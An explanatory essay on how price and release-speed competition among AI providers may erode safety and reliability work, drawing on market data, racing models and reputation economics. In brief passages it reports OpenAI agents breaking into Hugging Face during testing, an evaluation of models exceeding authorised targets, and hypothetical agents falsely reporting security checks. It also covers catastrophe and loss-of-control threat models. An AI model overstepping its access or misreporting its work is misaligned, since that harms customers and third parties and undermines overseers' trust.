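# Price, release speed and reliability in the commercial AI market: does competition push providers to cut safety work?

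## How AI models are sold, and what reliability and safety mean to a buyer

Large language models are computer programs trained on huge collections of text. They answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long jobs with little supervision. Most businesses that use them rent them from providers, which compete on price, on how soon they release new models and on how well the models work. Providers also pay for safety work, meaning the testing, training, safeguards and monitoring meant to prevent harm to customers or anyone else. Some people who follow the industry think competition leads each provider to cut this work because a rival might cut it first, while others think customers who pay for quality will prevent that.

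### Who sells what

A developer trains a model, and a host runs it and answers customers' requests. Customers send these requests through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the model, and pay for each use. One company often both develops and hosts a model. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Competition depends a lot on whether a model's developer publishes its files. The developer of a closed model keeps the files and decides who may host it, while anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied price and usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and from Microsoft's Azure cloud. In late 2025, most closed models had a single host, while 14 open-weight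 models had at least ten each. The number of hosts rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mainly because new firms entered to host open-weight models. The number of closed-model developers stayed at ten from April 2025.

Pricing also differs between open-weight and closed models. Weighted by use, open-weight prices changed in 10.5% of the weekly observations and closed-model prices in 0.9%. At equal benchmark scores, open-weight models cost about 90% less. Yet they drew under 30% of the traffic, so most of the use went to models that cost far more and offered something the benchmarks don't measure, which may include reliability.

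OpenRouter is an example of a marketplace where many hosts offer the same model files. According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company passes on each host's price without a markup, earns a fee when customers buy credit, and moves a request to another host if the first returns an error. By default, OpenRouter favours hosts that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds, then chooses among the cheapest, weighting each by one over the square of its price. A host that charges twice as much as a rival is therefore a quarter as likely to be chosen, and a 10% price cut raises a host's weight by about 23%. Customers can override this and sort hosts by price alone, by speed, or by signals of how dependably the model operates other software.

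OpenRouter's customers are mostly app makers and young firms, and programming accounts for nearly half of its recent traffic, so its figures are less representative of buyers such as banks and hospitals.

### How sellers bill for use

Sellers measure use in tokens, pieces of text roughly the length of a short word. Input tokens are what the customer sends, and output tokens are what the model writes. Cached tokens are input that the host has already processed and stored, such as the standing instructions at the top of every request. OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adds up the results, and other sellers do much the same. Many models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a request before answering, and the customer pays for those too.

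Suppose a programming agent (a model that works through a job in many steps) sends 50,000 tokens, of which 40,000 repeat earlier text and come from the cache, and gets 3,000 tokens back, reasoning included. The rates in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the most capable models on sale, are $8 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The request costs:

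10,000 × $8/1m + 40,000 × $0.20/1m + 3,000 × $40/1m = $0.08 + $0.008 + $0.12 = $0.208

Without the cache, the request would cost $0.52. A job with 500 such requests costs $104 with the cache. The other rates below come from *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's running log of model prices.

| Model | Input, per million | Cached, per million | Output, per million | The example request |
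|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 20.8 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | 21.6 cents |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), from 1 December 2026 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 10.8 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI's small model) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 0.29 cents |

These sums leave out some extra charges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a rate card for an older model that lists a charge for writing text into the cache, a surcharge on very long prompts and fees for some tools.

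List prices are a poor guide to the cost of a finished job, because models differ in how many tokens they need. GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all have rates of $0.10 and $0.50 for shorter prompts. But in charts from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that Willison describes, a task at a high reasoning setting costs about 10 cents with Luna, 12 with Ember and 25 with Haiku. The firm also reports that running its tests on Google's Gemini 4 Argon cost $2,407, including $313 for visible output, $815 for reasoning and $897 for cache writes. A seller can therefore change what a customer pays or gets by changing how long the model reasons, without changing the list price.

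Providers charge extra for some kinds of quality. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster, and 10% more to keep processing inside the United States. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, its page for the OpenAI model, lists the same 10% premium for keeping requests in one region. No comparable option lets customers pay for a model that has had more safety testing. The cost of that testing is included in the price of every token, and customers can't see how much it adds.

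### Four parts of reliability

Reliability here covers four things, and a service can do well on one while failing on another.

**Uptime** is the share of time that a service responds to requests. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% uptime for its API over the 90 days to 26 August, equivalent to nearly 12 hours of outage. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026, or about a quarter of an hour of outage. These figures can't be used to rank the two providers, because the periods differ and OpenAI warns that its figure averages over all customer tiers, models and types of error. When agents run unattended, an outage can also delay their work or prevent it from being done. During an outage on 13 November, Anthropic (2026) told customers that scheduled tasks could start over two hours late and that some had not run.

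**Unchanged behaviour** means that a model behaves the same in June as it did when the customer tested it in March. This can fail with open-weight models because a host can store each of the model's numbers at a precision of 16, 8 or 4 bits. Lower precision makes the model cheaper to run but can alter its answers, and the name on the listing may stay the same. Genkit's *OpenRouter plugin*, documentation for a toolkit that programmers use to build AI applications, describes a setting that restricts requests to hosts using a chosen precision, next to one that caps the price.

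**Correct results** are what most people mean by a model that works. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) quotes the programmer Theo Browne on a small error. Browne had asked the new Astra to build a video game level. Two hours in, the agent stopped to ask which of two internal file names another part of its own process should use, a question Browne could not answer. Such errors raise the cost of a finished task. That cost is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate, but only if the customer can recognise a failure and tries again. At an 80% success rate, the 20.8-cent request costs 26 cents per finished task; at 50%, it costs about 42 cents. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra on the promise of fewer retries, less rework and a lower cost per task.

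**Staying within authorised limits** matters more as models do more on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the targets it has permission to touch. Without the commercial product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, and the incident had given it a strong reason to fix this particular fault. Astra's result is therefore encouraging about that fault, but weaker evidence that the model stays within limits in general.

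### Harm to people outside the sale

A customer has reasons to pay for all four. Third-party harm, which falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, is different, but it often overlaps with harm to the buyer. If an agent reports security checks it never ran on a bank's software, the bank has paid for work it didn't get, and its account holders are exposed. If an agent breaks into another firm's computers while working for a customer, it harms that firm and gets the customer into legal trouble. In both cases, a careful buyer would pay to prevent harm to others purely out of self-interest.

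To a customer who wants help writing malicious software or making a weapon, a safeguard that blocks the request is a defect, because it stops the model from doing what the customer ordered.

Safety measures also affect honest customers. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic automatically sends many flagged biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models, and by default it keeps customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A vaccine researcher or security tester gets a weaker product unless Anthropic admits them to a verification programme. OpenAI made a similar trade-off in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that the lower price came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI acknowledged may interfere with some legitimate security research. Customers will push for narrower filters. Anthropic has already revised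 the biology filter on an earlier Fable model and reported substantially fewer false alarms. That could come from a more accurate filter or a looser one, and customers who notice only that there are fewer refusals would be equally pleased with either.

### Price pressure and time pressure

Competition on price and competition on release date probably threaten different kinds of safety work. Price competition affects what a seller pays for again with each request, including spare computers for busy hours, higher numerical precision, longer reasoning, and the software that screens requests and monitors agents. Corporate buyers put a lot of pressure on price. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that their worry about cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

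Safety work that a developer has to finish before launch can delay a model's release. This work includes testing for dangerous abilities, giving outside evaluators time, and retraining the model when a test reveals a problem. It may cost little, but the delay can shorten the developer's lead over its rivals. If a developer expects its model to lead for 16 weeks before a rival overtakes it on a date the developer can't influence, four more weeks of testing use up a quarter of that lead. A filter on requests, once it works, causes no delay but adds a little to the cost of every request.

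Sixteen weeks is a plausible figure. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter typically kept its place for only a few months, and that none of the ten leading models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Developers clearly watch each other's launches. Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, shortly after Altman's internal "code red" memo moved company resources to ChatGPT in response to Google's Gemini 3. Willison reports that two OpenAI models came out in 2026 about an hour after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This timing does not prove that any developer skipped a test.

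Price pressure should be strongest on companies that host open-weight models, because they sell identical files against as many as twenty rivals. The developer has already done any safety training, so hosts have little left to cut except running costs. Developers of closed models face few or no rival sellers of the same model, so pressure to release quickly should affect them more, although they also cut prices in 2026. The two pressures are connected, since thin margins eventually leave less money for testers and a late launch loses revenue.

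### Why a direct answer is hard

An obvious test of whether competition reduces safety work would be to compare companies' spending on it before and after a rival cuts prices or launches a model, but companies publish little about that spending. Anthropic's filing for a public share sale, released in October 2026, opened its business to unusual scrutiny, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that is right, even a company's own description of its safety spending is doubtful evidence, because companies have a motive to understate that spending to investors and overstate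 it to regulators.

Better accounts would only partly show whether competition reduces safety work. An engineer who stops an agent from giving false reports of its work improves the product and makes it safer, so an accountant could book those hours under either heading. If a provider delays a release by a month for extra tests, its accounts don't record the revenue it forgoes. Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Google would have spent without competitors. Outsiders have to infer the effect of competition from what buyers pay for and put in their contracts, how the service's measured performance changes from month to month, and which models were released early, late or not at all.

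## The view that competition wears down safety and reliability

On this view, competition can wear down safety even when companies are neither careless nor greedy. Suppose every developer would rather spend another month testing its next model. A developer that takes the month alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. So they all skip it, and they all sell riskier products without gaining an advantage over each other. Economists call this a collective action problem. It is usually called a race to the bottom when firms cut safety or quality.

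Most of the formal work is about competition to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the economy or escape human control, a much larger prize than API sales. Only some of it applies to ordinary commercial competition, depending on what each model assumes.

### A small example

The following game is an illustration and does not describe any real company. Each of n firms puts a share x of its effort into speed and the remaining 1 − x into safety. A firm's chance of winning the market is its own x divided by the total for all firms. The winner keeps the prize with probability 1 − x, and otherwise its product fails and it gets nothing. A firm can therefore expect this fraction of the prize:

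x(1 − x) / (x + the rivals' total)

Take two firms that have agreed to put only 10% of their effort into speed. Each expects 45% of the prize. If one of them quietly goes up to 23%, its expectation rises to 54% and the other's falls to 27%, so the other now has a reason to speed up too. This continues until they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Setting the derivative to zero, with all firms choosing the same x, gives:

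n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, so x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

The safety share is 2/3 with two firms and 5/9 with five, and it approaches one half as the number of firms grows. Most of the drop comes from the first rival, since a firm alone in the market would put almost nothing into speed. The share never falls below half because a firm whose product fails loses its own prize.

The example assumes that speed and safety draw on one budget, and that safety work does nothing to win customers. Suppose instead that an hour of safety work helps a firm win the market a quarter as much as an hour spent on speed. With five firms, the share of the budget spent on safety then rises from 56% to 74%. If an hour of safety work helps at least four ninths as much, no firm gains by cutting safety. So even in this simple game, whether firms race depends on how much buyers notice and reward safety work.

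### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model of a race between AI teams. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. For a start-up that would go bankrupt if it came second, e is close to 1. When μ is large, capability determines the winner, and a team gains little by lowering its safety level.

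Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only added ε to its risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Risk rises with the number of teams because each team wins less often and so is less often exposed to the risk it adds, while the gain from lowering safety is as large as before.

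If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to full safety, so a team that is barely ahead takes fewer precautions than one with a large lead. At the same values of μ and e, the risk is now 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

More competitors make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill is very important (μ = 5). Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. By the model's formulas, with e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3% in this case, but raises it from 56% to 72% when μ is 1.

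The market for frontier models looks most like the case of public capabilities, because developers publish test scores at launch and outside firms rank the results. In that case, both the number of developers and the gap between the top two matter, and the gap has been small in this market. The percentages are not forecasts, because the theoretical model assumes that zero safety makes disaster certain and that a single winner takes everything, and neither is true of the commercial AI market.

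### From a single race to a product market

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then researchers at OpenAI, applied the argument to ordinary business in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They began from the standard view that customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products, but argued that these reasons are weaker in AI than elsewhere. In their account, buyers can't inspect a neural network any more than passengers can inspect aviation software, and even developers have trouble predicting failures. Much of the harm falls on people who bought nothing, and some of it could exceed what any company can pay. Regulators may lack the technical knowledge to write good rules.

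Competition further weakens the remaining incentive for safety work because it makes speed more valuable. If one company cuts its testing to launch sooner, its rivals can expect to place lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues thought this could continue until winning was worth almost nothing.

They also asked why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market first, don't race to the bottom. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies pay for much of the harm when a drug fails. If so, competition destroys safety only where companies escape much of the cost of failure. A price war is also a collective action problem for sellers, but buyers mostly benefit from it.

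The same three acknowledged that much of their argument depends on the advantage of being first. Companies that enter later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer rules, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh the leader's. They described their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios" in which at least a moderate first-mover advantage exists. They also noted that AI development might have no finish line, only a perpetual effort to stay ahead. That description fits the commercial market better than a single race does, and companies would still have an incentive to hurry as long as several are close together and none has an entrenched lead.

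*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a commercial launch in which two firms each choose between releasing now and spending a period on beta testing, which gives an imperfect signal of whether the product is safe. Releasing now has a negative expected payoff in the short run, but a firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market later. If the tests are perfect, the firms would earn the most in total if both waited, but they may still both release immediately.

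Two firms have more incentive to rush when their products are built alike, because if one product is safe, the other probably is too. A head start is worth most when the rival also has a sellable product. If the rival's product proves unsafe, the careful firm gets the market even without a head start. Most large language models use similar methods, so their makers have more reason to hurry than firms with unrelated technologies would.

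The model can also produce the opposite result, in which firms wait too long. When tests are poor, the best way to learn whether a product is safe is to watch someone else sell a similar one, so each firm may wait for another to go first. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome shifts from a race to too little early entry, and then to no early entry with or without competition. Choi and colleagues therefore give a reason to expect rushing mainly with products that their makers think are probably safe. Most AI model releases fit that description, which suggests that firms in a rush typically cut checks they expected the AI model to pass.

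### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In the models so far, a company that has a disaster loses its prize. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled a disaster that hits every firm, whoever causes it, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe given that one of them reaches AGI. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

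Racing for something with a negative value can be rational, because a firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe that another firm causes. As Dziuda put it in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The small example reproduces this result if it is changed so that every firm loses an amount equal to the prize when the winner's product fails. The equilibrium becomes x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1). The table gives each firm's expected value as a percentage of the prize.

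| Firms | Safety share, failure costs only the winner | Expected value per firm | Safety share, failure hurts everyone | Expected value per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 75% | 0% |
| 5 | 56% | 11% | 71% | −14% |
| 10 | 53% | 5% | 69% | −24% |

With five firms, each expects to lose 14% of the prize by racing. A firm that invests nothing in speed while the other four continue expects to lose 29%, so it keeps racing. The firms are more careful than in the first version because they lose more from a failure, but they would all be better off without the race.

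In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since they then have enough for both speed and safety. In the model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower can also lead its rivals to slow down. That gives companies a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, so a chief executive who warns about AI while spending billions on it is not necessarily a hypocrite.

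This part of the argument applies least well to everyday reliability. If one provider's service goes down or its agent deletes a customer's files, its rivals gain customers. The result about negative prizes holds only when all firms share the harm, as with loss of control over AI or a scandal that turns the public against the whole industry.

### Stopping when others might not

The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied why it is hard for companies to agree on a slower pace even when they would all prefer one. In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Each advance of the leading technology adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms'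 profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends at the point where the profit from pulling ahead of a stationary rival no longer outweighs the added risk. A firm that stops there knows the other will see it and stop too. Competition still raises this limit. With one set of illustrative values, the limit is 1.0 on the model's technology scale if the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, and 3.5 if a one-unit lead wins 73% of the market.

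The limit can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first then falls behind until its rival notices, and the risk continues in the meantime. Both firms may find it best never to stop, in which case disaster is certain. If they can detect a stop quickly enough, they always stop eventually, though each is tempted to wait for the other. If a firm believes its rival might not stop under any circumstances, never stopping can again become the only equilibrium.

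Something similar probably applies to testing before a launch. Developers can see when a rival releases a model, but it is much harder to see how thoroughly the rival tested it. A developer that delays a launch by a month to test its model can't easily confirm that the others are doing the same.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated the size of these forces by modelling the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power to use for research, chosen to maximise their own joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

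The difference comes from how much risk a month's delay has to remove before a lab will accept it. For N labs, this hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start raises a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month

Under a common rule, the hurdle is only the discount rate, 0.25%. A racing lab counts just a third of the danger it adds for the industry, which triples the effect of the discount rate, but most of its hurdle comes from the contest for the prize. In the main calculation, two labs take 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%, while four or five labs take 15 months and the chance is 81%.

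These figures depend on Gan's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at that speed, so the model isn't evidence that labs really race that fast. The share of the extra risk due to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if Gan removes the contest before the shared-danger problem, 39% if Gan removes it after, and 65% on average. The model also leaves out any earnings from serving customers along the way, which are the main reason a commercial provider might have for being reliable.

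In Gan's model, a rule that requires more safety effort loses some of its benefit if it doesn't also limit speed. This result seems less dependent on the exact numbers. When every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs move more of the rest into research, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, and in the model it doesn't slow the race.

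### What one more week of testing costs

How strong the temptation is depends on how much a company gains by being early. Models lead on OpenRouter for only a few months, and companies' shares of use also shift quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's share peaked at about 50% in early 2025, that Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and that xAI took a substantial share from both after a launch in late August. The ten leading models of December 2025 held around 60% of use, up from about 30% in September.

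Some early customers stay with a model after it loses its lead. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) tracked how many users of a model were still active on OpenRouter in later months. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, a far higher share than among people who started later. The researchers suggest that customers build the first model able to do a valuable job into their systems, which makes switching a nuisance. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models on Microsoft's Azure still sent more than 90% of their traffic to one of them.

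These figures can be used to estimate roughly what a week's delay costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model earns $10 million a week during the 16-week lead in the previous section's example, which ends on a fixed date, and that 40% of the business then stays for another 26 weeks. The lead is worth $160 million and the customers who stay are worth $104 million. Launching a week later loses $10 million of the first sum and about a sixteenth of the second, or $6.5 million. The total loss is $16.5 million, around 6% of what the launch would have earned. If customers arrive gradually, the developer loses nearer 12% of its earnings during the lead, because it in effect gives up the last and busiest week.

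This is probably an overestimate. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly took demand from older Sonnet models, and a developer that delays a release can keep selling the old model. If half the new model's sales would have gone to its predecessor at the same price, a week's delay costs about $8 million. Testing can also run while the company prepares other parts of the launch.

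The retention figures may also overstate the value of being early. The study, by OpenRouter staff and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is observational, and people who adopt a model in its first month may be heavier users who would have stayed anyway. It also contains evidence against rushing. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never gained a loyal group of early users, and Aubakirova and colleagues infer that these models were not the first to solve any important problem. A model that comes out early but can't be trusted with the customer's job would presumably do no better.

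Whether a developer should pay for the week of testing depends on what the testing might prevent. If a serious fault would do $500 million of damage and the company would bear all of it, a week that costs $16.5 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the fault by 3.3 percentage points. If the company would bear only $100 million and outsiders the rest, the week would have to lower the chance by 16.5 points to be worthwhile for the company. Many weeks of testing would lower the chance by an amount between those two figures, which would benefit society but lose the company money. A shorter lead doesn't necessarily make this worse. If the developer led for eight weeks instead of 16, a week's delay would take a larger share of the launch's earnings but still lose the same $10 million of lead revenue.

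In Gan's calibration, a week's delay lowers one lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 32.9%, which reduces its expected prize by roughly 1%. That is a smaller fraction than on OpenRouter, but the prize may be thousands of times larger. A company that believes it is competing for permanent leadership of the industry could rationally skip tests that a company thinking about this quarter's sales would run.

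### Evidence from other kinds of race

None of this shows that companies behave as the models predict. Data from other fields are better, because researchers there can measure both competition and quality.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used what was known about a protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The more promising proteins drew more competing teams, and their structures were finished faster and at lower quality.

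Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins were simply harder to study well by looking at scientists in large structural genomics projects, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among them, the links between a protein's promise, speed and quality were weaker, which suggests that the race itself helped lower quality. The parallel with AI is fairly close, because rushing lowered the quality of work that skilled people cared about and that others could later inspect. But in science the first team gets almost all the credit, while the second-best AI model can still sell very well.

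Car inspections provide evidence on harm to outsiders, since drivers usually want their cars to pass but other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The design is weaker than that of the protein study because competition was not assigned at random, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways. Still, the loss of customers whose cars failed shows how competition could push facilities to be lenient.

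An AI provider that refuses a dangerous request is like a garage that fails a dirty car, because the customer can try a competitor. But price limits left the garages few other ways to compete, and Bennett and colleagues expected leniency to be worst under such limits. AI providers can also win customers with lower prices or a better model, so they should depend less on leniency.

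## The view that customers who pay for quality protect it, and its limits

Most businesses that buy AI want a model that does the job and doesn't embarrass them. If they leave any provider that fails to deliver this, competition gives providers a reason to keep quality high. Competition has the opposite effect in emissions testing, where garages have a reason to be lenient because drivers want their cars to pass.

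Leaders of AI companies extend this argument to safety. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made the case in WIRED's December 2025 interview *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly*. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Fortune (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, making a similar point: "Businesses value trust and reliability." Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reported that the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business.

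These statements come from people who are selling the product. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei has also admitted that it is difficult to balance safety with commercial pressure. Economists worked out long ago when the wish to keep customers is enough to make a seller maintain quality, and their answer applies fairly directly to AI.

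### What a seller loses by cheating

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) describes a market where no courts enforce promises, buyers can't judge quality before they pay, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. A cheated buyer can only stop buying. Klein and Leffler made this threat as strong as possible by assuming that every buyer hears about the cheating at once and never buys from the firm again.

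Even then, every firm cheats if the price only just covers the cost of good quality. Such a firm makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers therefore have to pay more than the ordinary competitive price. Klein and Leffler compared the extra to "protection money" that consumers pay to make firms keep their promises.

How much extra depends on four things. Suppose a provider sells one unit of service a week at price p. Good service costs cH to supply and a degraded version costs cL. In any week of degraded service, customers notice with probability d, and if they do, they all leave for good. The provider discounts future money at a rate of r a week. It can then compare the gain and the loss from a week of degraded service:

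- The provider saves cH − cL.
- If it keeps its customers, it earns p − cH every week, and this stream is worth (p − cH)/r.
- The cut destroys the stream with probability d, so the expected loss is d(p − cH)/r.

Good service pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving. Multiplying both sides by r gives:

d(p − cH) ≥ r(cH − cL)

The same condition applies to a provider that plans to degrade its service permanently. It earns p − cL a week until customers notice. Those earnings are worth (p − cL)/(r + d), which exceeds (p − cH)/r only when the condition fails.

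When customers always notice a cut, d is 1 and the condition gives the price premium in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983). An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), also covers customers who sometimes miss a cut. It uses safety features as its example of something buyers find hard to judge even after buying the product.

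Suppose good service costs $10, degraded service costs $8, and the provider discounts at 0.2% a week, or about 11% a year. If customers always notice within the week, the lowest price that keeps the provider honest is:

$10 + 0.002 × $2 / 1 = $10.004

If they have only a 2% chance of noticing each week, it is:

$10 + 0.002 × $2 / 0.02 = $10.20

At $10.20, honest service is worth $0.20/0.002 = $100 to the provider, and degraded service is worth $2.20/0.022, which is also $100.

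So a margin of 2% is enough to protect a kind of quality whose absence customers take nearly a year, on average, to notice. This is a strong argument for the market, because it holds even if customers aren't experts and providers aren't virtuous, as long as the provider expects to be in business for a long time and earns a modest profit on each sale.

### Where the extra profit goes

A price above cost should attract new firms, which would normally push it back down. In Klein and Leffler's account the price can't fall, because buyers know that a cheaper seller would have no reason to be honest. Firms instead compete by spending on things that become worthless if their customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive shop sign or a celebrity's appearance in an advertisement. The celebrity doesn't need to use the product, because buyers can infer from the spending itself that the firm expects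 to earn the money back through years of sales. The spending works like collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

Equipment that a firm can't resell and long contracts with suppliers work in the same way. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If its customers left, Anthropic would have to find someone else to take that capacity. A small host that rents chips by the hour and sells an open-weight model can stop renting at short notice. By this reasoning, a large developer has much more to lose from a bad reputation than a small host, though large commitments also put pressure on a developer to keep its sales growing.

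In Shapiro's model, a new firm that offers good quality must at first sell it at the price of the worst quality, because buyers don't yet have a reason to trust the firm. Its later profits make up for this early loss. An established firm's high margin may therefore be compensation for the losses it took to earn its reputation, rather than a sign of monopoly power.

A few careful buyers can also protect the rest. *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a later extension of Klein and Leffler's theory, argues that a firm may keep quality high just to retain the customers who can see it. Suppose the price in the example is $20. An honest provider earns $10 per customer, and a provider that degrades the service earns $12 from each one who stays. If more than a sixth of customers notice the drop in quality immediately and leave, degrading the service loses money from the start. At a price of $10.20, more than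 nine-tenths would have to leave. A bank that tests its AI provider every day may protect a florist who never does, provided that both get the same service. API providers know which customer sent each request, so they could in principle give the bank better service than the florist.

### When the condition fails

A price war reduces the left side of the condition. Suppose customers have a 2% chance of noticing a cut in quality each week, and a rival forces the price down from $10.20 to $10.10. Honest service is then worth $50 to the provider and degraded service about $95, so a 1% price cut is enough to make cheating more profitable. At $10, cheating is more profitable however quickly customers notice.

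The buyers in Klein and Leffler's model would refuse to pay $10.10, because they know what good service costs and can work out that the price is too low to trust. Buyers of AI usually can't make that judgment. A host that drops its price by 30% may have bought better chips, written better software or started running a less precise copy of the model, and customers can't tell which from the price alone.

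Klein and Leffler also allow for a cheating firm to expand, which the condition above leaves out. If low-quality goods cost almost nothing to produce in large amounts, a firm can make so many bad sales before customers notice that no premium would deter it from cheating. Their example is money, which costs very little to print. At an interest rate of 5%, a premium can still work as long as a cheating firm wouldn't increase its output more than 20-fold. A host that stores a model at lower precision needs less memory, so it may fit more customers on the same chips, but not 20 times as many. This failure is therefore unlikely in AI.

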